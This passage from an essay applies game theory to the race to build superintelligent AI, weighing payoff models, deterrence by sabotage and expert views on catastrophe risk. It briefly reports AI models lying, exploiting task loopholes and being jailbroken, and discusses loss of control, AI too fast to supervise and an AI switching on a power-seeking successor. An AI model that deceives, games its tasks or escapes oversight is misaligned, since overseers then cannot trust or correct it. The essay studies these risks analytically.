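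Ash also claimed that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same act. The post replies that this makes the AI race more like using nuclear weapons than building them. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma. If weapons cost 1 and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival, then T, R, P and S are 1, 0, −1 and −2. When two armed states are deciding whether to strike, the post sets these payoffs at −2, 0, −4 and −5. Striking first brings retaliation, so neither state wants to start. But a state that expects an attack does slightly better if it strikes too, since it may destroy some of the weapons aimed at it. This makes the decision a stag hunt, in which fear of retaliation plays the same role as fear of losing control does in the AI race.

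### How much a winner stands to gain

The threshold is low only if catastrophe is much worse than winning is good. A reader of the post questioned whether it is. Extinction destroys what exists now, but the winner of the race might use all the resources humanity could ever reach in space for whatever it values. On this view, W could be as large as |D| or larger. If W were ten times |D|, the threshold would be about 91%, and almost any developer would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

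The same reader first dismissed the objection, arguing that real decision-makers don't add up value across the universe, and then saw that self-interest could lead to the same conclusion. For someone who would otherwise die of old age, superintelligence might mean living more or less forever. Grace had also noticed that, although a delay makes little difference to posterity, people alive today could miss what they think of as a "utopian eternity". An elderly leader who thought this way, and considered only their own life, would have a great deal to gain by winning and only a few years to lose in a catastrophe.

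The post's author replied that most government officials are not thinking about life extension, although the heads of AI companies might well be. The reader expected officials to take life extension seriously at about the same time as extinction, because both concerns follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. If so, the belief that makes leaders fear a race would also make some of them more eager to race. How much more eager would depend on the length of the pause, since a leader who expected to outlive it would lose less by waiting.

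The model also sets R at 0, which assumes that a pause would leave the world as it is. If developers used the pause to learn how to control the AI, and so had a good chance of sharing its benefits later, R would be higher. At R = 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. A leader who thought the status quo was getting worse would put R below 0, and at −0.5 the threshold rises to 15%.

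Losing might also be less terrible than the post assumes. The reader thought that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers, and that most of the losers' values would survive if the two sides shared many of them. A milder loss doesn't change the threshold, but the author agreed that it could produce a deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, when the danger is very small. With W = 2, L = −1 and D = −9, this happens when p is below about 5%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 18%, and a stag hunt above that.

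Even if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the people in charge may put p at less than 10%. In response, the post cites some heads of AI companies who have publicly given figures of 10% or more, and others who have called the risk real without giving a number, but a footnote says that anyone whose estimate is below the threshold is still in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who put p at 5% would prefer to pause only if they thought catastrophe was more than 19 times as bad as winning is good.

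The model uses the same p for a developer racing alone and for two developers racing each other, and this simplification matters more than its exact numbers. A developer whose rival had stopped would have time to be careful. Suppose a developer racing alone had a 5% chance of losing control, and the winner of a two-sided race had a 20% chance. T, R, P and S would then be 0.5, 0, −1.8 and −1.4. Racing alone would beat mutual restraint, and pausing alone would beat mutual racing, which is the order of payoffs in chicken.

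## The case that the race is a game of chicken

The race is a game of chicken if each developer most wants to race alone but would rather let its rival win than have both race (T > R > S > P). This requires three conditions. A lone winner has to have a good chance of controlling its AI, the loser has to survive in a tolerable position, and a race between the two has to be worse for each than losing.

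Few writers apply chicken to AI by name. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) do so in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a collection of 1,535 scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations. It includes 379 games of chicken, but they associate chicken with brinkmanship and treat races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas. Their counts are poor evidence of which game is more common, because the AI model that sorted the risks matched each strategic risk to three games on average. Most of the case for chicken comes from people who describe what could go wrong if all sides race, without naming the game.

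### An example in which each side races half the time

Suppose racing brings a developer a benefit of 1, as in Conitzer's model. A developer racing alone causes expected damage of 0.5 to each side, and two racing together cause 2 to each. A lone racer gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the rival that paused gets −0.5. If both race, each gets 1 − 2 = −1.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
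| **A races** | 0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A does better to race (0.5 against 0). If B races, A does better to pause (−0.5 against −1). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side races and the other pauses. Mutual pausing is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain 0.5 by racing.

In a third equilibrium, neither side can predict the other. If B races with probability q, A's expected payoffs are:

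- from racing, 0.5(1 − q) − q = 0.5 − 1.5q
- from pausing, −0.5q

Racing and pausing give A the same expected payoff when q is one half. The same is true for B, so each side races half the time. Both race a quarter of the time, both pause a quarter of the time, and one races alone the remaining half. Each side gets −0.25 on average, compared with 0 if both paused. Neither side has to choose at random for this to happen. Each only has to be so unsure of what the other will do that racing and pausing look equally good.

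Both sides race less often when a joint race would do more damage. If it did damage of 3 to each side, each side's payoff from mutual racing would be −2. Each would then race a quarter of the time, and both would race only one time in sixteen.

The example assumes that a developer that pauses alone suffers only the damage from its rival's AI. If the winner also dominated the loser, lowering the loser's payoff by a further 0.75, the payoff for pausing alone would be −1.25. The payoff for mutual racing would still be −1 if the two racers stayed level and neither dominated the other, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and treats losing as fatal. In what it calls the "suicide region", Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple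 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy. Chicken fits only if a government would rather take a lower place in such a hierarchy than face the dangers of a joint race.

### Why two racers might be worse than a victorious rival

One possible reason is that competition makes both developers careless, while a lone racer has time to be careful. Misjudging a rival can make this worse. As *Information Hazards in AI Races* explains, a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. If two developers overestimate each other, both may cut safety work unnecessarily.

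This explains why P might be low, but chicken requires P to be lower than S, so the danger the second racer adds must outweigh the value to it of having its own AI. Conitzer thinks the damage from two racers probably adds up only partly. That would rule out chicken, which requires two racers to do more than twice the damage of one. But Conitzer's model gives each AI a fixed level of risk, so it doesn't account for a developer hurrying because of a rival.

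Other models also leave this out. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must either race or pause, and a state that races takes the same precautions whether or not its rival races too. None of the four possible "worlds" they identify is chicken. The closest is "Subversion", in which the leading state pauses and the trailing one races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find an equilibrium in which the leading firm may pause while the other catches up. In their model the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a second racer adds no danger unless it takes the lead. In both models, who holds back depends on which side is ahead, whereas in chicken it could be either.

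The other possible reason is that a joint race might end in sabotage or war. Two states with rival projects could attack each other's data centres, and in the simplest version of Root's model they always sabotage each other. But a state that has paused can attack too. If it would, racing alone is also dangerous, and T may fall below R. The risk of attack therefore makes the race a game of chicken only if a state is much more likely to attack when it is racing than when it has paused. Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests the opposite, since a state that can't expect to win the race has more reason to use force. Carelessness is therefore a more plausible reason to think the race is a game of chicken.

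### What chicken rewards

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in 1960 that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Suppose, in the example, that A publicly vows never to pause and would lose 1 in investment and reputation by breaking the vow. If B races, A now gets −1.5 by pausing and −1 by racing. If B pauses, A gets −1 by pausing and 0.5 by racing. A will race in either case, so B does better to pause, and A gets 0.5. But if B makes the same vow at the same time, both race and each gets −1.

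A promise that a company could quietly drop would convince nobody, so breaking it has to hurt the company. Compute that a developer has already paid for is also a weak commitment, because the chips can serve existing customers during a pause. Debt that the developer could repay only by selling a better model would be a stronger one.

A reputation for recklessness can have the same effect as a vow. In the example, B does better to pause whenever it thinks A is more than 50% likely to race. A can make B think so by seeming to believe that the danger is small, even if it doesn't. A developer that talks openly about its fear of a joint race suggests to its rivals that it would yield. In a stag hunt, the same admission would reassure a rival that wanted to pause.

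Chicken also rewards whoever moves first, as long as the other side can see the move. If A is already racing, B's best reply is to pause. In a stag hunt, the first mover does better to pause visibly, because its rival would then pause too.

The Effective Altruism Foundation uses the term "commitment race" for a contest to make such commitments first, and warns that AI systems or their overseers might enter one. It is unsure whether transparency would help. A country that watches its rival closely may notice dangerous commitments in time to stop them, but a country also has less reason to make such a commitment if its rival can't see it.

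In the Cold War crises that Snyder and other scholars compared to chicken, states could not commit themselves completely to standing firm. A government can instead practise brinkmanship, which Schelling described as deliberately creating a risk that neither side fully controls. Each step makes disaster a little more likely, and the side less willing to bear the risk gives way.

### Deterrence by sabotage

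*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could start with covert operations to degrade the training of the rival's AI, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

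Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already have a reason to threaten rivals' AI projects, because a rival's AI would endanger them whether or not the rival kept control of it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a forecast that great powers will use force to prevent a rival from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence could be stable if states made clear how they would escalate, gave one another some visibility into their data centres and built them far from cities.

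Such a threat lowers T, the payoff for racing alone. Suppose that sabotage stops a lone racer with probability s, before its AI does any good or harm, and that the failed attempt costs the racer c. Then

T = 0.5(1 − s) − cs

Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if T is below 0, which means that

s > 0.5 / (0.5 + c)

Sabotage has to succeed more than half the time if a failed attempt lowers the payoff by 0.5, and more than 83% of the time if it lowers the payoff by only 0.1. In chicken, pausing is already the better reply to a rival that races, so a threat of sabotage that meets this threshold turns the game from chicken into harmony.

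Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote and answer this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. In the formula, the objection means that c is 0, and then no threat short of certain sabotage deters anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that by ignoring warnings it would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. Both the spending and the stronger response would raise c. But if that response is war, the state making the threat has to be willing to fight one.

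That willingness can start a second game of chicken. Suppose a state can certainly stop a lone racer but expects to be harmed in doing so, perhaps because the racer will retaliate. In the example, the state loses 0.5 by tolerating the racer. It will attack if it expects to lose less than that by attacking, and back down if it expects to lose more. A racer that vows to treat sabotage as an act of war is trying to raise the expected loss, and a rival that promises to attack regardless is trying to show that the vow will not stop it. Each hopes the other will yield, and if neither does, they fight.

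Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer for the lower steps of the ladder. Nuclear retaliation does little for a country that a first strike has already destroyed, whereas sabotage removes a danger to the state that carries it out. Sabotage can also work without anyone knowing who was responsible, so a covert cyberattack may carry very little risk for the attacker. That makes the threat easier to believe than a driver's threat to crash. They also argue that frontier AI projects are easy targets, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and the supply chain for chips is fragile. But if states protected their projects better, a rival would have to use more force, and the risk to the attacker would rise.

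There are precedents for both attack and restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that feared for its survival might be more willing to attack than the United States was in the 1960s, but China could retaliate far more heavily now. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford questions whether either country could get far enough ahead to pose such a threat. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney put American and Chinese AI only months apart. Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

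Hendrycks and Khoja therefore propose to make recursive self-improvement itself the red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a red line set at a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis also warned that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that most projections put the time needed at months or years, and that inspections would allow states to set an earlier red line if necessary.

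Even with enough time, two governments may disagree about whether one of them has crossed the line, since AI is taking over AI research gradually. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, contrasts this with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But taking down a power grid is a deliberate attack, whereas a laboratory could cross a vague line in AI research through ordinary work, while its government still believed that the rival would tolerate that work.

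The post also argues that the prospect of superintelligence would make racing the dominant strategy despite the threat of sabotage. This follows because its payoff table gives the winner an infinite prize, which outweighs any finite punishment, however small the chance of winning. But the post accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone, and if that loss were also infinite, the table could not show that racing was worthwhile.

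Hendrycks and Khoja say that many objections to MAIM apply to the race itself, which would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed a doctrine of deterrence. They accept that rational states could not avoid escalation without cooperative measures, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. Their more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement, so that a state could show it was not racing and its rival would not have to guess when to attack.

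## How much danger one racer creates, and how much a second adds

In Conitzer's model, the race can be a game of chicken only if the second racer adds more damage than the first one does, and a stag hunt only if it adds less. The general form of the model shows why. Racing brings the racer 1 and the rival nothing, and each racer's AI does expected damage r to both sides. If the damage adds up, one player's payoffs are:

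- T = 1 − r
- R = 0
- P = 1 − 2r
- S = −r

A player who races gains 1 and suffers an extra r, whatever the rival does. Racing is therefore dominant when r is below 1, and pausing when r is above 1. Mutual racing leaves both players worse off than mutual pausing only when r is above 1/2. So r = 1/4 gives deadlock, 3/4 a prisoner's dilemma and 3/2 harmony. Conitzer says that at 3/2 racing "makes no sense at all", and thinks most people at the FAR.AI meeting would have put r much higher still.

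If the second racer adds no danger, P is 1 − r instead, and r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks this game is closer than harmony to an argument people actually make for starting, that the other side will go ahead and create the danger anyway, so we might as well have the benefits.

### The flammable house

The traditional stag hunt story fits this game badly, because hunters have to do something difficult together to catch a stag, whereas developers who pause only have to refrain from acting. Conitzer offers a different story.

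Two people rent the two halves of a house. The builder seems to have cut corners and may have used flammable materials. Both tenants like candles. If the materials are flammable, one lit candle in either half will burn down the whole house and everything the tenants own. Otherwise, they can safely light as many as they like. The risk is high enough that a person living there alone would never light one. But a tenant whose neighbour already lights candles can't save the house by not lighting any, so both may go on lighting them.

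Conitzer calls this situation crazy and finds habit the best explanation for how two people could end up in it. Perhaps the tenants have always used candles too small to start a fire. One day the shops sell only large ones, and each tenant still expects the other to light one as usual. AI developers may likewise be so used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious AI that they expect everyone to do the same with self-improving AI.

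*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a habit like this brings a gain in every round but can still be a mistake. In each round, T, P, R and S are 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, which is a deadlock, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe expect 59 each. Two who always play unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk that each has built up, so they do worse than the safe players once p passes about 13%. Each player's risk threatens only that player, whereas a fire in Conitzer's house also burns the neighbour's belongings.

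Conitzer thinks the tenants should be able to agree to stop, because the large candles so obviously change the game. AI developers may get no such signal. If they hand their research over to AI gradually, it is as if the candles grew slightly every month, and there is no particular day on which the old habit stops being safe. Conitzer also worries that the story makes the danger sound too well understood, because the tenants know they fear a fire, while nobody knows exactly what self-improving AI would do.

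### Between one racer's damage and two

Conitzer works out only two cases, in which the damage either adds up or doesn't add up at all. A second number, k, covers the others. Let two racers together do k times the damage of one. Then k is 2 if the damage adds up and 1 if the second racer adds nothing. Only P changes, to 1 − kr, and three comparisons decide the game:

- Racing alone beats mutual restraint (T > R) if r < 1.
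- Racing is the better reply to a racer (P > S) if 1 − kr > −r, which is the same as (k − 1)r < 1.
- Mutual racing beats mutual restraint (P > R) if kr < 1.

The second racer adds (k − 1)r of damage. A developer whose rival is already racing compares this added damage with its own benefit of 1 and ignores the damage its rival will do in any case.

In a stag hunt, r must be above 1, so that nobody wants to race alone, and (k − 1)r must be below 1. Both can hold only if k is below 2. In chicken, r must be below 1 and (k − 1)r above 1, which requires k to be above 2. These are the values of r that produce each game:

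| k | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never | Never |
| 1.5 | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Never | Above 2 |
| 2 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Never | Never | Above 1 |
| 4 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.33 | Never | 0.33 to 1 | Above 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma covers the widest range of r when two racers do twice the damage of one (k = 2). Chicken replaces it over most of that range as k rises above 2. The range shrinks to nothing as k falls towards 1, because a racer then gets the same payoff whether or not its rival races, so if racing alone is worthwhile, racing together is too.

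That last result depends on Conitzer's assumption that a rival's AI doesn't affect a developer's payoff apart from the damage. A different value can change which game the developers are playing, although it leaves every best reply unchanged and Conitzer says it would not affect the argument. If a rival's AI lowers a developer's payoff by a further 0.5, perhaps through lost markets or influence, then with k = 1 and r = 0.75, T, R, P and S become 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −1.25. This is a prisoner's dilemma instead of a deadlock. RAND's model can produce a prisoner's dilemma for a similar reason, although its second racer adds no danger.

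A high estimate of r also makes the stag hunt harder to sustain. If r is 10, racing is the better reply to a racer only when k is below 1.1, so the second racer must add less than a tenth of the first one's damage. Someone who thinks AI is that dangerous, and that a second project makes things even moderately worse, should expect harmony. A developer that wanted to stop its rival from winning, as well as to gain the benefits of its own AI, would have more reason to race and would tolerate a somewhat higher k.

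### What could make k small or large

The flammable house has a k of 1 because the tenants share one building. Rival developers might similarly share one unsolved problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine an AI's behaviour, and nobody can adjust those numbers to give the AI a particular goal or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. If every developer relies on the same kind of training, and that training can't produce a safe superintelligence, then the first project already creates most of the danger.

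Two projects might also fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that each AI has an independent probability p of causing the same catastrophe. The probability that at least one of them does is 2p − p², so k is 2 − p. At p = 10%, k is 1.9, and at 50% it is 1.5. So k can exceed 2 only if the race makes each AI more dangerous than it would have been alone.

Many people on both sides of the argument over whether to race expect a second racer to add danger. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, favours racing and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose it, but they agree that haste would leave less room for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing countries would find it much harder to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

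When developers rush, the game they face can depend on whether their projects share a weakness. Suppose that a developer working alone has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that racing doubles this to 10% for each, and that the harm from a catastrophe is 15 times the gain from racing. Then r is 0.75. If the two AIs fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe in a race is 19%, k is 3.8, and the game is chicken. If both would fail for the same reason, the chance is 10%, k is 2, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

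A race can also multiply the risk only so far. No probability can exceed 100%, so k can't exceed 1/p, where p is the lone developer's chance of causing the catastrophe. If p is 50% or more, k can't be above 2 and chicken is impossible. Chicken therefore fits only if you think a careful developer working alone would probably avoid catastrophe.

### The view that racing benefits everyone

People disagree about r partly because they imagine different outcomes. Conitzer's working group at the FAR.AI meeting came up with a very wide range of conditions under which self-improvement would make sense. Conitzer thinks the members had at least three kinds of AI in mind. The first is a stronger version of today's AI, better at hacking and proving theorems but still acting mostly through computers. The second runs factories and robots, but reasons in terms that people can follow. The third reasons in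 terms that people can't follow, so asking for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Conitzer sets the benefit at 1, so r is the damage relative to the benefit. An AI that changes little may do little harm and little good, so a mild outcome doesn't automatically mean a low r. The stronger argument for deadlock is that the benefit could be enormous.

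The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

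(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

This calculation counts only people alive today and treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom relaxes the second assumption in later versions of the model, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Counting only people alive today matters more for extinction, which would also prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for other work. He notes that when his earlier research included them, it found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

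The 97% figure also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, whereas deadlock requires mutual racing to be better than whatever the two sides would do if they both held back. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk and a two-year pause would halve it. Launching immediately gives an expected 1,120 years of life. At Bostrom's background death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 5% of people would die during the pause, but the survivors would face only a 10% risk, which raises the expectation to about 1,200 years. Both figures are far above the 40 years expected without a launch, so someone who accepted them would prefer a short pause to racing, and racing to a permanent ban.

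Under many of the assumptions in Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers could learn a great deal from studying the finished system. A developer with a rival close behind may lose its lead if it pauses. Two developers who agreed with Bostrom might therefore both want to race at first and then stop together.

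Deadlock is most convincing when the danger is very small. If the risk of launching now is 1%, a one-year pause could save at most 1% of people, while about 2.5% would die during it. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or chips and algorithms might keep improving, causing a sudden, dangerous jump in AI when the pause ended. These possibilities lower R, so they make deadlock more likely even for someone who thinks the danger is higher. But Bostrom recommends no policy, and says his models don't imply one by themselves.

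### The view that racing ruins even a lone racer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary, they argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is losing control of it. They expect this to end in human extinction if developers use anything like current methods. Their publisher, Penguin (2025), describes superintelligence as "a global suicide bomb". On this view, coming first brings no benefit, and a developer should hold back even if it has no rivals.

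Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, give some of the reasons for this pessimism. Developers have not solved even much easier versions of the problem. In 2025 users could still trick leading models into producing what their makers had tried to prevent, and models sometimes lied or exploited loopholes in their tasks. Harder problems may appear only once an AI is so powerful that humanity could not recover from a mistake. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to solve the problem before they build the first superintelligence, though they say they don't fully defend this view. These are good reasons to doubt that developers will succeed on the first attempt, but they don't show that failure is almost certain.

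In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reaches a similar conclusion by another route (Aguirre 2025). He writes that every racer sees intelligence as power and itself as the best steward of that power. He thinks that AI with high intelligence, generality and autonomy would absorb power instead of granting it. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways a race could end. Somebody might stop it, by agreement or by force. One side might win and prevent its rivals from continuing, but they would see this coming and might attack first. The racers might destroy one another's ability to race. Or several might reach superintelligence at about the same time, having had little chance to do the careful work that control requires. If they did keep control, hostile powers would each hold an extremely dangerous weapon.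 Aguirre concludes that unless somebody stops the race, it will end in a catastrophic conflict or a victory for the AI.

Aguirre goes further in a second 2025 paper, *Control Inversion*, which argues that even an AI that shared human values might be impossible to control, because it would think too fast and in too much depth for anyone to supervise. He compares the AI's makers to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company. The paper allows that a safe path might exist in theory, if developers built systems they could formally verify and expanded them very gradually, but says this would mean reversing current practice almost completely.

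These arguments support harmony only if they also give a developer reason to hold back when its rival doesn't. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), for example, argues that a hasty winner faces the same risk of losing control as anyone else, so winning has negative expected value. That puts T below R, but T is also below R in a stag hunt. If AI is certain to kill everyone no matter who builds it, T, P and S are all the same, and a developer whose rival is racing has nothing to gain or lose by joining in. Pausing is then better if racing has any cost, or if there is any chance that the rival will fail while a second project succeeds in building the fatal AI.

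Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose an agreement led by the United States and China, with inspections and limits on computing power. In a true harmony game, the two countries would need none of this. The proposal makes sense because countries act on their own estimates of the danger. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and a government that agreed with those experts might still think the prize worth racing for. Racing could ruin both countries even while each believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

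An AI that designs its successors might face this choice too. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, that could switch on a second AI built to accumulate power. The second AI would use all its resources to gain more power and return nothing to the first. An AI that understood this would leave the second one switched off, for the same reason that a person should. This result is a formal version of harmony, and it suggests that self-improvement might sometimes stop by itself. But the AI would have to foresee that it would lose control, and if it feared a rival's successor, it might have a reason to take the risk.

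### Whether anyone gains from an AI that nobody controls

In the flammable house example, Conitzer assumes that the tenants will escape any fire, and admits in a footnote that this is unrealistic. They lose their belongings but have still enjoyed their candles. Similarly, Conitzer's racer keeps its benefit of 1 however much damage its AI does. This assumption is reasonable if people would survive the damage. A company might well make a fortune before its AI brought down the internet, which Conitzer mentions as a milder alternative to the end of humanity. But if the AI killed everyone, the racer would get only what it had earned or enjoyed before then.

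An uncontrolled AI might also be harmless or even kind. Aguirre concedes that a world full of such AIs might be good for people to live in, although it would no longer be theirs. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often don't end up conquering others. Its author thinks that an AI whose goals differed from its makers' would be much more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate or eradicate them.

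If the author is right, r is lower than most people at the FAR.AI meeting believed. But this gives a developer little reason to come first. An AI that obeys nobody has no obvious reason to favour the country that built it, so any benefits it gave people might reach the loser as readily as the winner. To gain by racing against a racer, a developer needs benefits that it would miss if its rival alone built the AI.

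Several models of the stag hunt therefore pay a racer only if it wins and keeps control. In the model that yielded the 10% threshold, with payoffs W for winning, L for losing and D for catastrophe, a developer whose rival is racing gains this much by racing too:

P − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2

The term for catastrophe cancels out because the danger is the same whichever side wins. With W = 1 and L = −1, the gain is 1 − p, which falls to zero as loss of control becomes certain. In Conitzer's model with k = 1, the gain stays at 1 however high the danger is.

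A small gain is also easy to outweigh. If the second racer raises the probability of catastrophe from p to p + e, and D is −9, the gain from racing is 1 − p − 9e, which is positive only if e is below (1 − p)/9.

| Chance of losing control with one racer | Gain from racing too, if that adds no danger | Added danger that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.6 percentage points |
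| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points |

If one racer alone has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, a developer could accept a lot of extra danger to avoid losing to its rival, and the game may remain a stag hunt. At 90%, the game would become harmony if a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by even two percentage points. The developer would then do better to pause and hope that its rival avoided catastrophe.

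## Whether danger restrains a developer whose rival may be racing

When a rival is already racing and either side's AI would be equally dangerous, the chance of catastrophe does not affect a developer's choice about whether to race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the AGI race on this basis and concludes that a worse catastrophe would not slow it. In the stag hunt models, by contrast, greater danger makes a pause easier to sustain.

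### A race to deploy first

Tan has in mind the United States and China, which are both already developing AGI and must each decide when to deploy it. If a player waits τ years to do safety research, the probability that its AGI does what its makers intend is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.5, the probability is 39% after one year, 78% after three and 92% after five. But the game ends as soon as one player deploys, so a player who waits may come second.

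Suppose that AGI deployed now has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which would cost each player C. Safe AGI is worth V to the player who deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs I. The expected payoffs are then:

- from deploying first, (1 − p)V − pC − I
- from coming second, −pC

A player does better to come first if (1 − p)V is greater than I, which means that

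V > I / (1 − p)

Both players bear the expected loss pC whoever deploys, so it disappears from the comparison. It matters only if a player asks whether deploying AGI is worthwhile at all. The payoff from deploying first is above zero if

V > (I + pC) / (1 − p)

Between these two thresholds, a player expects to lose by deploying AGI but expects to lose even more by letting its rival deploy first. Tan calls this range of values the "suicide region". A higher C raises the second threshold and leaves the first where it was, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. With V = 10, I = 1 and p = 20%, the first threshold is 1.25 in every row of this table:

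| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from coming second | Advantage of coming first | Second threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | −4 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 50 | −3 | −10 | 7 | 13.75 |
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 7 | 26.25 |

In the last two rows V is below the second threshold, so both players are in the suicide region, even though the advantage of coming first is still 7.

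Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that holds back survives as long as its enemy fears retaliation, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking first. Holding back from AGI does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes in this way.

Danger can even speed up the race if each player believes its own AGI would be safer. If a player puts the risk from its own AGI at 20% and the risk from its rival's at 30%, the advantage of coming first rises to 12 when C is 50 and to 17 when C is 100. Tan calls the extra advantage the "saviour premium", and argues that it makes the developers who worry most about careless rivals race hardest. By the same arithmetic, a developer that thought its rival was more careful would have less reason to race.

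Tan argues that a warning shot would not by itself make governments cooperate, although people often predict that a limited disaster, such as an AI cutting off power to hospitals to balance the grid, would frighten them into it. A warning shot might raise each player's estimate of C, but C affects the choice between coming first and coming second only by increasing any saviour premium.

Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to make governments change the payoffs. They could require whoever deploys first to post collateral, and keep it if the AGI had no safety certificate. Only the first player would bear that loss, so it would not cancel out. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With C at 50, a share of about 48% would make both players wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

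### A rival that might stop

Comparing first place with second makes sense for a player whose rival is about to deploy. If the rival would hold back, the player can also hold back, so that nobody deploys AGI and both get R, which is 0. T is the payoff from deploying first, and S is the payoff from coming second. If both race, each has an even chance of either, so the expected payoff, P, is the average of T and S. With C at 50, T, R, P and S are −3, 0, −6.5 and −10, which is a stag hunt. With C at 20, they are 3, 0, −0.5 and −4, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

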